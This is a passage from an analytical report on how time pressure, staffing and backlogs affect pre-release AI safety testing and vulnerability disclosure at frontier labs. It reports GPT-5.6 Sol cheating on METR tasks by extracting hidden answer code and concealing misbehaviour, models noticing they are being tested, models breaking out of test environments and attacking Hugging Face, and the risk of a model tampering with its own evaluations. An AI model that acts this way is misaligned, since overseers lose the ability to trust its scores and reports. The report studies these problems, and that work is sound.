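Part of the time pressure comes from how long the tests take to run. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks, each of which takes the model 16 hours, and wants five attempts at each. That makes 250 runs and 4,000 hours of running time. If the evaluator can do 20 runs at a time, the testing takes 200 hours, or more than eight days, not counting the time needed to read the results.

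The 16 hours are the time the model spends on the task, whereas METR's task lengths refer to how long a skilled person would need. A 16-hour run is long but plausible for the hardest tests. In OpenAI's browser trial, Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success.

The general formula is

running time = tasks × attempts × hours per run ÷ runs at a time

The result is slightly optimistic because it assumes that every slot is always busy. In the example, the last round has only ten runs for 20 slots, so the runs actually take 13 rounds of 16 hours, or 208 hours. The next table shows the effect of changing one number.

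| Tasks | Attempts | Runs at a time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 200 hours (8.3 days) |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 400 hours (16.7 days) |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 40 hours (1.7 days) |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 16 hours |

A window of eight days, or 192 hours, such as the UK institute had for Opus 4.5, would be slightly too short for the first of these set-ups. In three days of continuous running, an evaluator could finish four rounds, or 80 of the 250 runs. If a bug then forced a restart, as it did for METR, the evaluator would lose all 80.

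Cutting the number of attempts saves the most time without extra computing power, but it makes the test more likely to miss a dangerous ability by chance. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it can carry out a dangerous task 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 70% chance of missing this ability, while five attempts have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Anthropic can run many more repetitions in its own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, it ran Opus 4.6 on each task 15 times, or 1,335 runs in all.

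Running more tests in parallel saves time without this loss, so OpenAI's argument about automation has some merit. With enough computing power, all 250 runs could finish in 16 hours. Adding more machines wouldn't reduce that time further, because each run takes 16 hours.

Automation also saves less time on the work that follows. METR used a monitor built on an OpenAI model to search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and staff read them all and judged that 14 were real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered METR's estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

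Such judgements mattered far more with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Faster machines would have produced the estimates sooner, but someone would still have had to interpret them.

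### Shared access and the cost of computing

In the example, the evaluator could run 20 tasks at a time. Outside testers often can't choose that number. According to Axios, they frequently share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon hit the usage cap and can't run large evaluations before the launch. Halving the number of simultaneous runs has the same effect as halving the testing window. A developer could therefore give evaluators far more useful time by raising their limits, without moving the release date.

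Long tests are also expensive to run. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at that point, although tokens beyond 5 million made only a modest difference. If each of the 250 runs in the example used the full budget, they would use 8 billion tokens. At $8 per million input tokens, the price OpenAI and Anthropic charged for their leading models in November 2026, that would cost $64,000. The actual total would be higher because output tokens cost more. A large developer can afford this, but it is a serious expense for a small nonprofit that tests several models a year.

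Building a hard test can cost more than running it. Chris Canal, the chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed his concern and suggested that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet, which would have meant looking for weaknesses in other people's systems instead of running a controlled test.

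### Earlier versions

Evaluators can start sooner if they test an unfinished version of the model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which it received a week before the release, and the UK institute and Apollo Research both began their work on Opus 4.6 with early versions. But further training can change the model, so a reassuring result may not apply to the version that customers get.

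Testing a checkpoint instead of the finished model matters more in some cases than in others. The UK institute later confirmed that its findings appeared to be representative of the final Opus 4.6, which supports OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times that checkpoints can be close to the finished model. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that even a supposedly final version can be the wrong one to test.

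Developers can reduce the problem by testing throughout training. Anthropic evaluated several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities included the scores from all of these versions, so a strong result from an earlier version still counted if the final version did worse. Outside evaluators can test this way only if they get access to the earlier versions.

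### Dependence on the developer

Lawrence Chan told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from developers granting access voluntarily. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and free tokens. It worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports before publication.

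METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its work only for confidential information, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR asks the public not to treat its evaluations as robust formal oversight.

More testing time would not remove evaluators' dependence on information from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on benchmark scores and accounts of internal incidents that OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which reassured METR because it suggested that the company would notice worse problems too. But if a later model seemed better behaved, METR could not tell whether it had improved or had only learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional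 test before release cannot check this, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop better experiments, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

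In its three working days, the UK institute saw no attempt by Opus 4.6 to sabotage AI safety research. It found that the model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. To get these results in time, it tested only a limited number of scenarios about one kind of sabotage, which it listed as a limitation. Three days can be enough to answer a narrow question that an evaluator has already prepared for, but not to invent a new method when the old one stops working.

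Some evaluators think it is a mistake to focus on testing in the last days before a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before any customer has it. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, supports his argument. If he is right, evaluators need earlier access, and extra days before launch would solve only part of the problem.

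### When the model repairs its own tests

Developers' own staff have better access than outsiders, but they are also short of time. The clearest admission is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic writes there that it used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the systems that were testing the model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

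Everyone who reads a test score has to trust the software that produced it. Suppose a test of hacking skill keeps crashing, and an engineer asks the model being tested to fix it. The model gets the test running by rewriting part of the scoring code. If the new code wrongly marks some successful attacks as failures, the model will look less dangerous than it is. An engineer with a free afternoon might notice the error, but one who has to deliver results that evening may approve the change without fully understanding it.

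Anthropic warns that teams may accept code they don't fully understand as models become more capable and "development timelines remain compressed". Its main concern is a misaligned model that tampers with the tests on purpose. It judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it thinks models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures, but did not describe them in that section.

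The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 has no such goals may come from systems that the model helped to repair. The UK institute used its own set of tasks and also found no sabotage, so the argument is not completely circular. But that check lasted three working days, and Apollo's produced no assessment. Anthropic's two reasons also don't cover honest mistakes, such as a faulty fix written by a model with no bad intentions.

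The passage is unusually good evidence of time pressure because it comes from the developer, which had nothing obvious to gain by publishing it. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic did not say how many days its staff had, what set their deadline or whether they dropped any tests. Anthropic also calls its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had yet attempted in the same card. That is consistent with time pressure, since a larger set of tests takes more work to finish by the same date.

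A similar remark appears in the card for the next Opus model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of its alignment assessment, the part of the card about whether the model behaves as intended, to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and published the resulting review. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the review said that Anthropic had put the assessment together under time pressure, that questions about the model's awareness of being tested were still open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. A model's comments on a draft are not independent evidence of working conditions at the company, but these carry weight because Anthropic said it broadly agreed with them.

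Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, has no separate section on time pressure, though it again includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

Anthropic's automated audits of Opus 4.6 show why developers will probably keep using models for testing. In one set of investigations, Anthropic ran 20 automated auditors at once, had a model suggest 20 new lines of inquiry from their findings, and repeated this about 50 times. Human testers could hardly have done that many investigations before the release. The audits found real problems, including a case in which Opus 4.6 recognised that a synthesis would produce fentanyl and gave detailed guidance anyway. OpenAI's claim that automation has made its testing more efficient is therefore plausible, but staff now also have to check the work of the models that do the testing.

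## How many people do the work, and how a backlog builds up

A short testing window does less harm if a developer has enough people to use it. Developers disclose little about the size of their safety and security teams, and the available counts measure different things.

### Counts of safety and security staff

The best-sourced figure is for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined the company's board in 2024, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people work on safety there, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item in a running report on the trial. They include the safety systems team, which builds guardrails and runs evaluations, and the preparedness team, which works on the Preparedness Framework. Others train models to follow human values, write the document that sets out how they should behave,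 or carry out investigations. These jobs aren't interchangeable, so someone who writes rules for a model's behaviour can't necessarily step in to test its hacking skill the week before a launch.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only people who do technical safety research full-time, and puts OpenAI at 15 and Google DeepMind at 30. Its author estimated team sizes partly from what the companies publish, and acknowledged that he may have undercounted and that he missed people who work on safety part-time. OpenAI may have hired between the two counts, but the definition probably explains most of the difference between 15 and 200.

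The only estimate that spans several companies comes from a column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which says the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts them at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. This is a rough guess, because Olson's counting method is undisclosed. The summary also mentions reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people. If the total includes that figure and Kolter's 200 for OpenAI, then about 170 work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

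The 3.4% safety share is a poor measure of workload. Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it hired only salespeople, the safety share would fall by almost half, but the safety team would have the same amount of testing to do.

For Anthropic alone, there is a hiring figure but no headcount. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* describes a drive in July 2026 to hire 32 safety and security specialists to work against misuse such as weapons development, cybercrime and fraud. It is an AI-generated summary of news articles and doesn't show how many of the 32 have started work.

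At xAI, a team of two or three would lose half or a third of its capacity if one person resigned. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a former engineer alleges that the company fired him after he raised safety concerns. Even if a court accepted his account, one dismissal would be weak evidence about staffing.

We found no headcount for Meta's safety team or for the security team at any of the five companies. The missing security figures matter more here because security teams handle most vulnerability reports. Without those figures, outsiders can't check the claim that too few people are reading the reports.

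### Departures and reorganisations at OpenAI

Most reports of turnover concern OpenAI, and only one gives the number of people a group lost. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) and that only about 16 remained. He had left in April 2024, so he was describing the later departures from outside. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

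The main changes since then have been to leadership and structure:

- **May 2024:** OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).
- **October 2024:** The AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, later testified that she left at the end of the year, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*).
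- **February 2026:** OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".
- **July 2026:** OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, as did Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams.
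- **August 2026:** Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year.
- **Around the start of October 2026:** OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned.

A company can lose a team's leader and still keep the team's staff. The seven mission alignment employees kept working at OpenAI, and Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of the research of the dissolved groups. A reorganisation can still slow the work, because people have to hand over tasks and learn whom to ask for a decision. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation that summer, just as those models were found to have broken out of their test environments.

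The reasons for the departures are also disputed. Axios attributed OpenAI's executive changes that summer mainly to strategy, and one of its sources described them as the overdue removal of underperforming leaders. But those changes included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the description may not apply to the safety staff. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* points out that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to launch products faster.

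An OpenAI spokesperson said the company dismissed the three researchers because they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Achiam, by then a former employee, objected that the kind of information mattered in judging whether such a serious step was justified, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the departures.

The most useful evidence about workload is the memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the July reorganisation. He told staff that the demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had shortened greatly. The result, he wrote, was "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Here a senior manager connects faster releases to more safety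 work, which supports the third link in the chain. However, Chen was justifying a reorganisation, and he described a coordination problem, not a shortage of staff. The intervals between OpenAI's major models also had not steadily shortened over the previous year, so he may have been counting smaller models or looking further back.

In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take enough care, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Commenters online suggested that people who resign for reasons of conscience should disclose how much company stock they own. That is a fair question about motive,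 but it has no bearing on whether Robinson's account is accurate.

Robinson's main complaint was about OpenAI's culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. If he is right, hiring more safety staff would not help unless managers also gave them time to find problems before a launch.

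### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks before the public could use them. Its leadership changed often. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and announced that he had become an intern at the company, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

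In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team, a job he held for about five months. "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper said the work continued, with senior people in existing teams now responsible for separate areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI reportedly called this streamlining. Among the outlets that repeated the story, Engadget mentioned staff cuts, whereas TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

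An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim on 18 August, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in its original article and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

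TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publication, but left the original text unchanged. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that OpenAI's statement did not contradict the account of senior staff taking over separate risk areas.

Both sides agree that several people lead the work, divided by subject, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. An outsider can't settle this without knowing who works with whom, who writes the overall assessment and whether the group has its own budget. The safest description is that Preparedness lost its dedicated head and that OpenAI says the team still exists.

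OpenAI described the change as a deeper integration of safety into development, according to CTech. There is a good case for this, because colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and the team's members may assess systems they don't know well. A cyber expert who works beside the engineers can notice a dangerous ability during training and ask for a change that day. Chen made a similar argument about the July reorganisation, saying that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

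Critics of the July reorganisation answered that safety staff who report to a research leader have less independence, and so less power to delay or stop a product. TNW raised a related concern about Preparedness, that it is harder to hold anyone to account for a bad decision when responsibility lies with several people inside the product teams than when a named team has a single head. OpenAI responds that these people all report to Jain. But she also oversees the rest of safety, so she probably has less time for catastrophic risk than a dedicated head would.

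Later events fit both views. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, which shows that the company could still act on a serious risk after the change. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made that decision, and the Preparedness Framework remained in force. One slowdown, made during intense public scrutiny of the Hugging Face attack, isn't enough to show which structure works better.

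### Why delay grows faster than workload

These headcounts don't show whether a team is overloaded, because that also depends on how much work arrives. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a team that seems to be coping can fall badly behind after a small increase in work.

Let *μ* be the number of reports that a team can handle in a week, and *λ* the number that arrive. The average time from a report's arrival to its completion, *T*, is

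*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

The formula follows from two facts. On average, a new report has *N* reports ahead of it. Each of those, and the new report itself, takes 1/*μ* weeks to handle, so *T* = (*N* + 1)/*μ*. The average number of reports in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by how long each one stays, so *N* = *λT*. For example, if ten reports arrive each week and each stays half a week, about five are there at any moment. Substituting *λT* for *N* in the first equation gives the formula.

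The table shows the result for a team that can handle 20 reports in a five-day week. Utilisation is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up.

| Reports arriving per week | Utilisation | Average time to completion | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Half a working day | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 1 day | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 2.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 5 days | 19 |
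| More than 20 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 reports a week to 19 less than doubles the work but makes each report take ten times as long. The increase from 18 to 19 alone doubles the time. At 21, the team falls behind by an average of one report a week and is about 52 behind after a year.

The delay arises because reports arrive irregularly and take different amounts of time. If they arrived at equal intervals and each took a quarter of a day, a team could handle 19 a week without a queue. But five may arrive on Monday and none on Tuesday, and one of Monday's five may take two days. A team with plenty of spare time soon catches up. At 95% utilisation, a team has only a quarter of a day to spare each week, so one such Monday can delay reports for weeks. The team can't use idle time before that Monday to get ahead, because the reports haven't arrived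 yet.

The formula applies when reports arrive at random, handling times vary widely, and the team works on one report at a time in order of arrival. If several people worked on separate reports, delays would be somewhat different but would still rise steeply as the team approached full capacity.

A backlog can grow because more reports arrive, for example when outsiders use AI to write them, or because a launch leaves the team less time to handle them.

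### What launches do to the backlog

Suppose that 16 reports arrive each week and the team can normally handle 20. A launch then takes up half the team's time for two weeks, so they can handle only 10 a week. For simplicity, assume that reports arrive and the team handles them at a steady rate.

During the two-week launch, the team falls behind by six reports a week, which leaves a backlog of 12. Once it is back at full strength, it can handle four more reports a week than arrive, so it needs three weeks to catch up. In total, the team is behind for five weeks.

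If launches are eight weeks apart, the team has six weeks to recover and needs only three. If they are four weeks apart, it has two weeks to recover, clears eight of the 12 reports and starts the next launch with four left over. Each later launch adds four more. After a year of 13 launches, the backlog is 52 reports, and the team would need 13 weeks without a launch to clear it.

In this example, the backlog starts to grow when the interval between releases drops below five weeks. At first, the team finishes each recovery with only a few more open reports than last time, which managers could easily mistake for a busy month.

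The size of a launch matters as much as the time between launches. Most of the gaps between OpenAI's major models were longer than 35 days, so the team in this invented example would usually have cleared its backlog before the next one. But between September and November 2026, OpenAI launched a model of any size every 19 days on average. If each of those launches had taken up half the team's time for two weeks, the backlog would have kept growing. Three of the five launches were smaller models, though, and developers don't disclose how much work those need.

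### When launch work always goes first

Managers may also decide that launch work always comes before outside reports, even those that have been waiting for days. Suppose launch work takes 60% of a team's capacity and reports take another 30%. The team is busy 90% of the time, so it can eventually finish everything, but reports wait much longer than launch work.

The standard formula for a queue with priorities shows how much the waits for launch work and reports differ. Launch work takes up a share *a* = 0.6 of the team's capacity, and reports take up a share *b* = 0.3. *R* is the average time left on the team's current job when a new one arrives, *L* is the average wait before the team starts a launch job, and *V* is the average wait before it starts a report.

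A launch job waits for the current job to finish and for the launch jobs ahead of it, which take *aL* to complete:

*L* = *R* + *aL*

A report also waits for the current job and for the launch jobs ahead of it. In addition, it waits for earlier reports (*bV*) and for every launch job that arrives during the wait and goes ahead of it (*aV*):

*V* = *R* + *aL* + *bV* + *aV*

The first two terms on the right equal *L*, so the equation becomes

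*V* = *L*/(1 − *a* − *b*) = *L*/0.1 = 10*L*

Reports therefore wait ten times as long as launch jobs before anyone starts them. If a job takes a quarter of a day on average, and handling times vary as before, a launch job waits just over half a day and a report waits about 5.6 days. If the team took everything in order of arrival, both would wait 2.25 days. Putting launches first shifts most of the waiting to the reports without creating extra work.

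A small increase in launch work delays reports far more than it delays launch jobs. If launch work rises from 60% of capacity to 65%, a launch job waits 0.7 days instead of 0.6, while a report waits 13.6 days instead of 5.6. A manager who follows only the launch schedule would hardly notice the change, but the researcher who sent the report might reasonably conclude that the company was ignoring it.

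Real teams don't follow such a strict rule. They triage reports so that urgent ones can go ahead of other work, and a serious flaw can be fixed quickly, as when OpenAI took 14 hours to fix the one Hacktron reported. The model applies better to reports that seem minor or that nobody has read yet. Those can include reports of serious flaws, since a team finds out how urgent a report is only by triaging it.

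The example also assumes that the same people do both kinds of work. At OpenAI, different groups write evaluations, train models and investigate abuse, so a launch could overwhelm one group without slowing another. The risk is greatest when a launch needs the security team, for instance to check access controls or secure a test environment.

### One shared team or several separate ones

Queue models also show that splitting a team can slow its work, which is relevant to the argument over Preparedness. If the team that can handle 20 jobs a week, with 10 arriving, is split into two teams that can each handle 10, with five arriving at each, the average time to completion doubles from half a day to one day. This happens because one team can be idle while the other has a queue. With 19 jobs arriving a week in total, the split raises the average from five days to ten.

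Embedded specialists could still be faster overall if they know the systems better and need fewer meetings. To cancel out the extra delay, the two teams would have to work only 5% faster at 19 arrivals, but 50% faster at 10. The time saved by integration therefore matters most when staff are already close to their limit. A central team is also less flexible than the model suggests, since a biologist can't usually take over a cyber test when the cyber experts are busy.

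Separation also helps with outside reports. If some staff handle only those reports, a launch can't take them away, and the priority rule no longer applies. However, they may have little to do in weeks with few reports, while their colleagues work late on a launch.

### What would stop the backlog

Modest hiring would be enough in the example with launches four weeks apart. With 10% more capacity, the team could handle 22 reports in a normal week and 11 in a launch week. Each launch would leave a backlog of 10, which the team could clear in the following two weeks. But new staff need training before they can help, and the people who train them have less time for reports. Borrowing people from elsewhere in the company, as Anthropic did when it temporarily reassigned engineers, can be quicker.

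Automation would have the same effect if it let the team finish more reports in a week. Software that sorts alerts or removes duplicates can do this, as long as staff don't spend the time they save checking for its mistakes. A tool that only acknowledges reports faster would improve first-response times without reducing the backlog.

All the rates in these examples are illustrative, and no developer is known to publish its own. Frequent launches could delay the handling of reports in the ways modeled here, but the models aren't evidence that this has happened at OpenAI or anywhere else. A company could test this by recording each week how many reports arrive, how many it closes and how long each waits for triage. If waits rise around launches while the number of arrivals stays the same, launches are probably taking staff away from the reports. If waits don't change, unanswered reports have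 some other cause.

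## What happens to a vulnerability report sent from outside

A vulnerability report goes through several stages that need different people, and it can stall at any of them, even at a company with plenty of free staff. The researcher first has to find the right channel. The company then acknowledges the report, triages it, reproduces the flaw, assigns it to engineers and repairs it. Payment and publication usually come last.

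### From the inbox to a published fix

Choosing where to send a report takes the researcher's time, not the company's, and the right channel isn't always obvious. For security flaws, OpenAI lists an email address and its page on Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other organisations. OpenAI also has an encrypted form for security incidents and a feedback form for problems with model behaviour. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for some kinds of misuse.

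Anthropic closed an older reporting programme on HackerOne and now directs researchers to its bug bounty. For jailbreaks, its responsible disclosure policy of February 2025 lists one email address and its bounty rules of May 2026 list another. Both addresses may reach the same people, but if they don't, a report can sit in the wrong inbox until somebody forwards it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a target of three business days for acknowledging a report. Software can send the acknowledgement, so meeting the target takes little or no staff time. Neither company sets a deadline for deciding whether a flaw is real or for repairing it, so either could meet its target and still leave a report unread for months.

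Triage needs skilled people. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) describes the queues he helped build at Bugcrowd. Obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible report can take an expert an hour to disprove. The designers accepted that work because missing a real flaw is worse. A missed flaw stays open, the researcher may stop sending reports, and the next person to find it may exploit it. At Elastic, a software company, analysts spend most of their triage time on reports they eventually close as informative or not applicable.

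To reproduce a flaw, staff often have to set up a copy of the affected software and repeat the researcher's steps. AI models make this harder because the same input can produce different results. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) accepts reports that hidden text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. If an attack works exactly half the time and a staff member tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times, so the staff member could easily reject a report that meets the rule.

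Once staff have confirmed a flaw, they have to find the engineers responsible for the faulty part. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams may transfer a report between their programmes, depending on its scope and who is responsible for the problem. HackerOne's chief executive, writing in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, notes that engineers then have to weigh the repair against their other priorities. They could easily put a launch with a fixed date first.

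Repairs can take a long time for good reasons. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands. It warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. One thorough fix may be better than many small ones, but a researcher whose report is closed while the flaw can still be exploited may reasonably feel ignored.

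AI-written patches still need checking. In August 2026, the security company 1Password found that 49.3% of AI-written patches in its test left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved. The patches improved when the AI had more background information.

Before paying for a report, a company must judge how severe the flaw is and who reported it first. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw that its staff can reproduce, and pays once when several flaws have the same cause. OpenAI can lower a report's priority at its own discretion but promises a detailed explanation.

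Researchers need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI tells them to keep details confidential until its security team authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

OpenAI reserves more freedom to publish when it reports flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish without permission if the recipient doesn't respond or fails to act diligently. A security engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI sends it.

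### The rules at five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises about security flaws. They differ more in how they treat problems with model behaviour.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public security bounty | On Bugcrowd | On HackerOne |
| First response | Aims to acknowledge within three business days | Promises to acknowledge within three business days |
| Rewards | Up to $100,000 for security flaws and $7,500 for safety flaws | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in an invited programme in 2025 |
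| Model behaviour | Accepts some agent hijacking and misuse; excludes jailbreaks from the public bounties | Excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the public bounty; takes reports by email |
| Legal protection | Yes, for research that follows the rules | Yes, for research that follows the rules |

The legal protection, called a safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion who qualifies, and both companies withdraw the protection from anyone who uses threats. The rules also require confidentiality, so publishing without permission could put the protection at risk. A researcher who gets no answer must either wait indefinitely or publish and accept that risk.

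Anthropic counts flaws in a research preview or beta product as "non-core" for the first month after release, a rule that matters especially when releases are frequent. If non-core flaws earn smaller rewards, researchers have less reason to examine these products when they are newest. The rule may also save Anthropic from paying top rewards for flaws its engineers already expect to fix.

OpenAI raised its highest security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Most researchers get far less. A year later, the average reward over three months was $590.95, according to Bugcrowd figures in Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Fortune (2023) reported an average of $1,287.50 for the first 14 flaws in April 2023, a small sample.

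OpenAI has rewarded more reports per month since it raised its maximum bounty to $100,000. It had rewarded 209 submissions by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 417 by March 2026, according to Quinn. The average rose from about nine a month over almost two years to about 17 a month over the next year. Higher rewards, more products and better AI tools could all have contributed. These counts exclude reports that OpenAI refused or hadn't yet judged, so they can't show how long researchers waited.

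For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the best overview of the rules comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, whose data run to August 2025. All three companies encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted:

- Google had a separate channel for reports of abuse and graded them by impact and probability. It accepted attacks that steal a model but excluded jailbreaks.
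- Microsoft had its own severity table for AI flaws. It updated its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust rewards.
- Meta excluded problems that staff could not consistently reproduce, and listed factors that would reduce a payment.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its open-source bounty programme. It promised an update in early 2027. Its other bounty programmes stayed open.

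### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues studied how AI companies in general treat reports from outside. They took 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a technology research firm, and searched for each one's reporting policy on bounty platforms, in a standard file that websites use for security contacts, and on the wider web. They found 168 policies. Of the 264 companies, 36% had no public reporting channel and 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

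Only 8% of companies that build models lacked a channel, compared with 36% overall, so the overall figure does not describe OpenAI, Anthropic or Google well. Of the companies that build models, 48% mentioned AI. Data science and machine learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel.

For the 48 companies that mentioned AI, the researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

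| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
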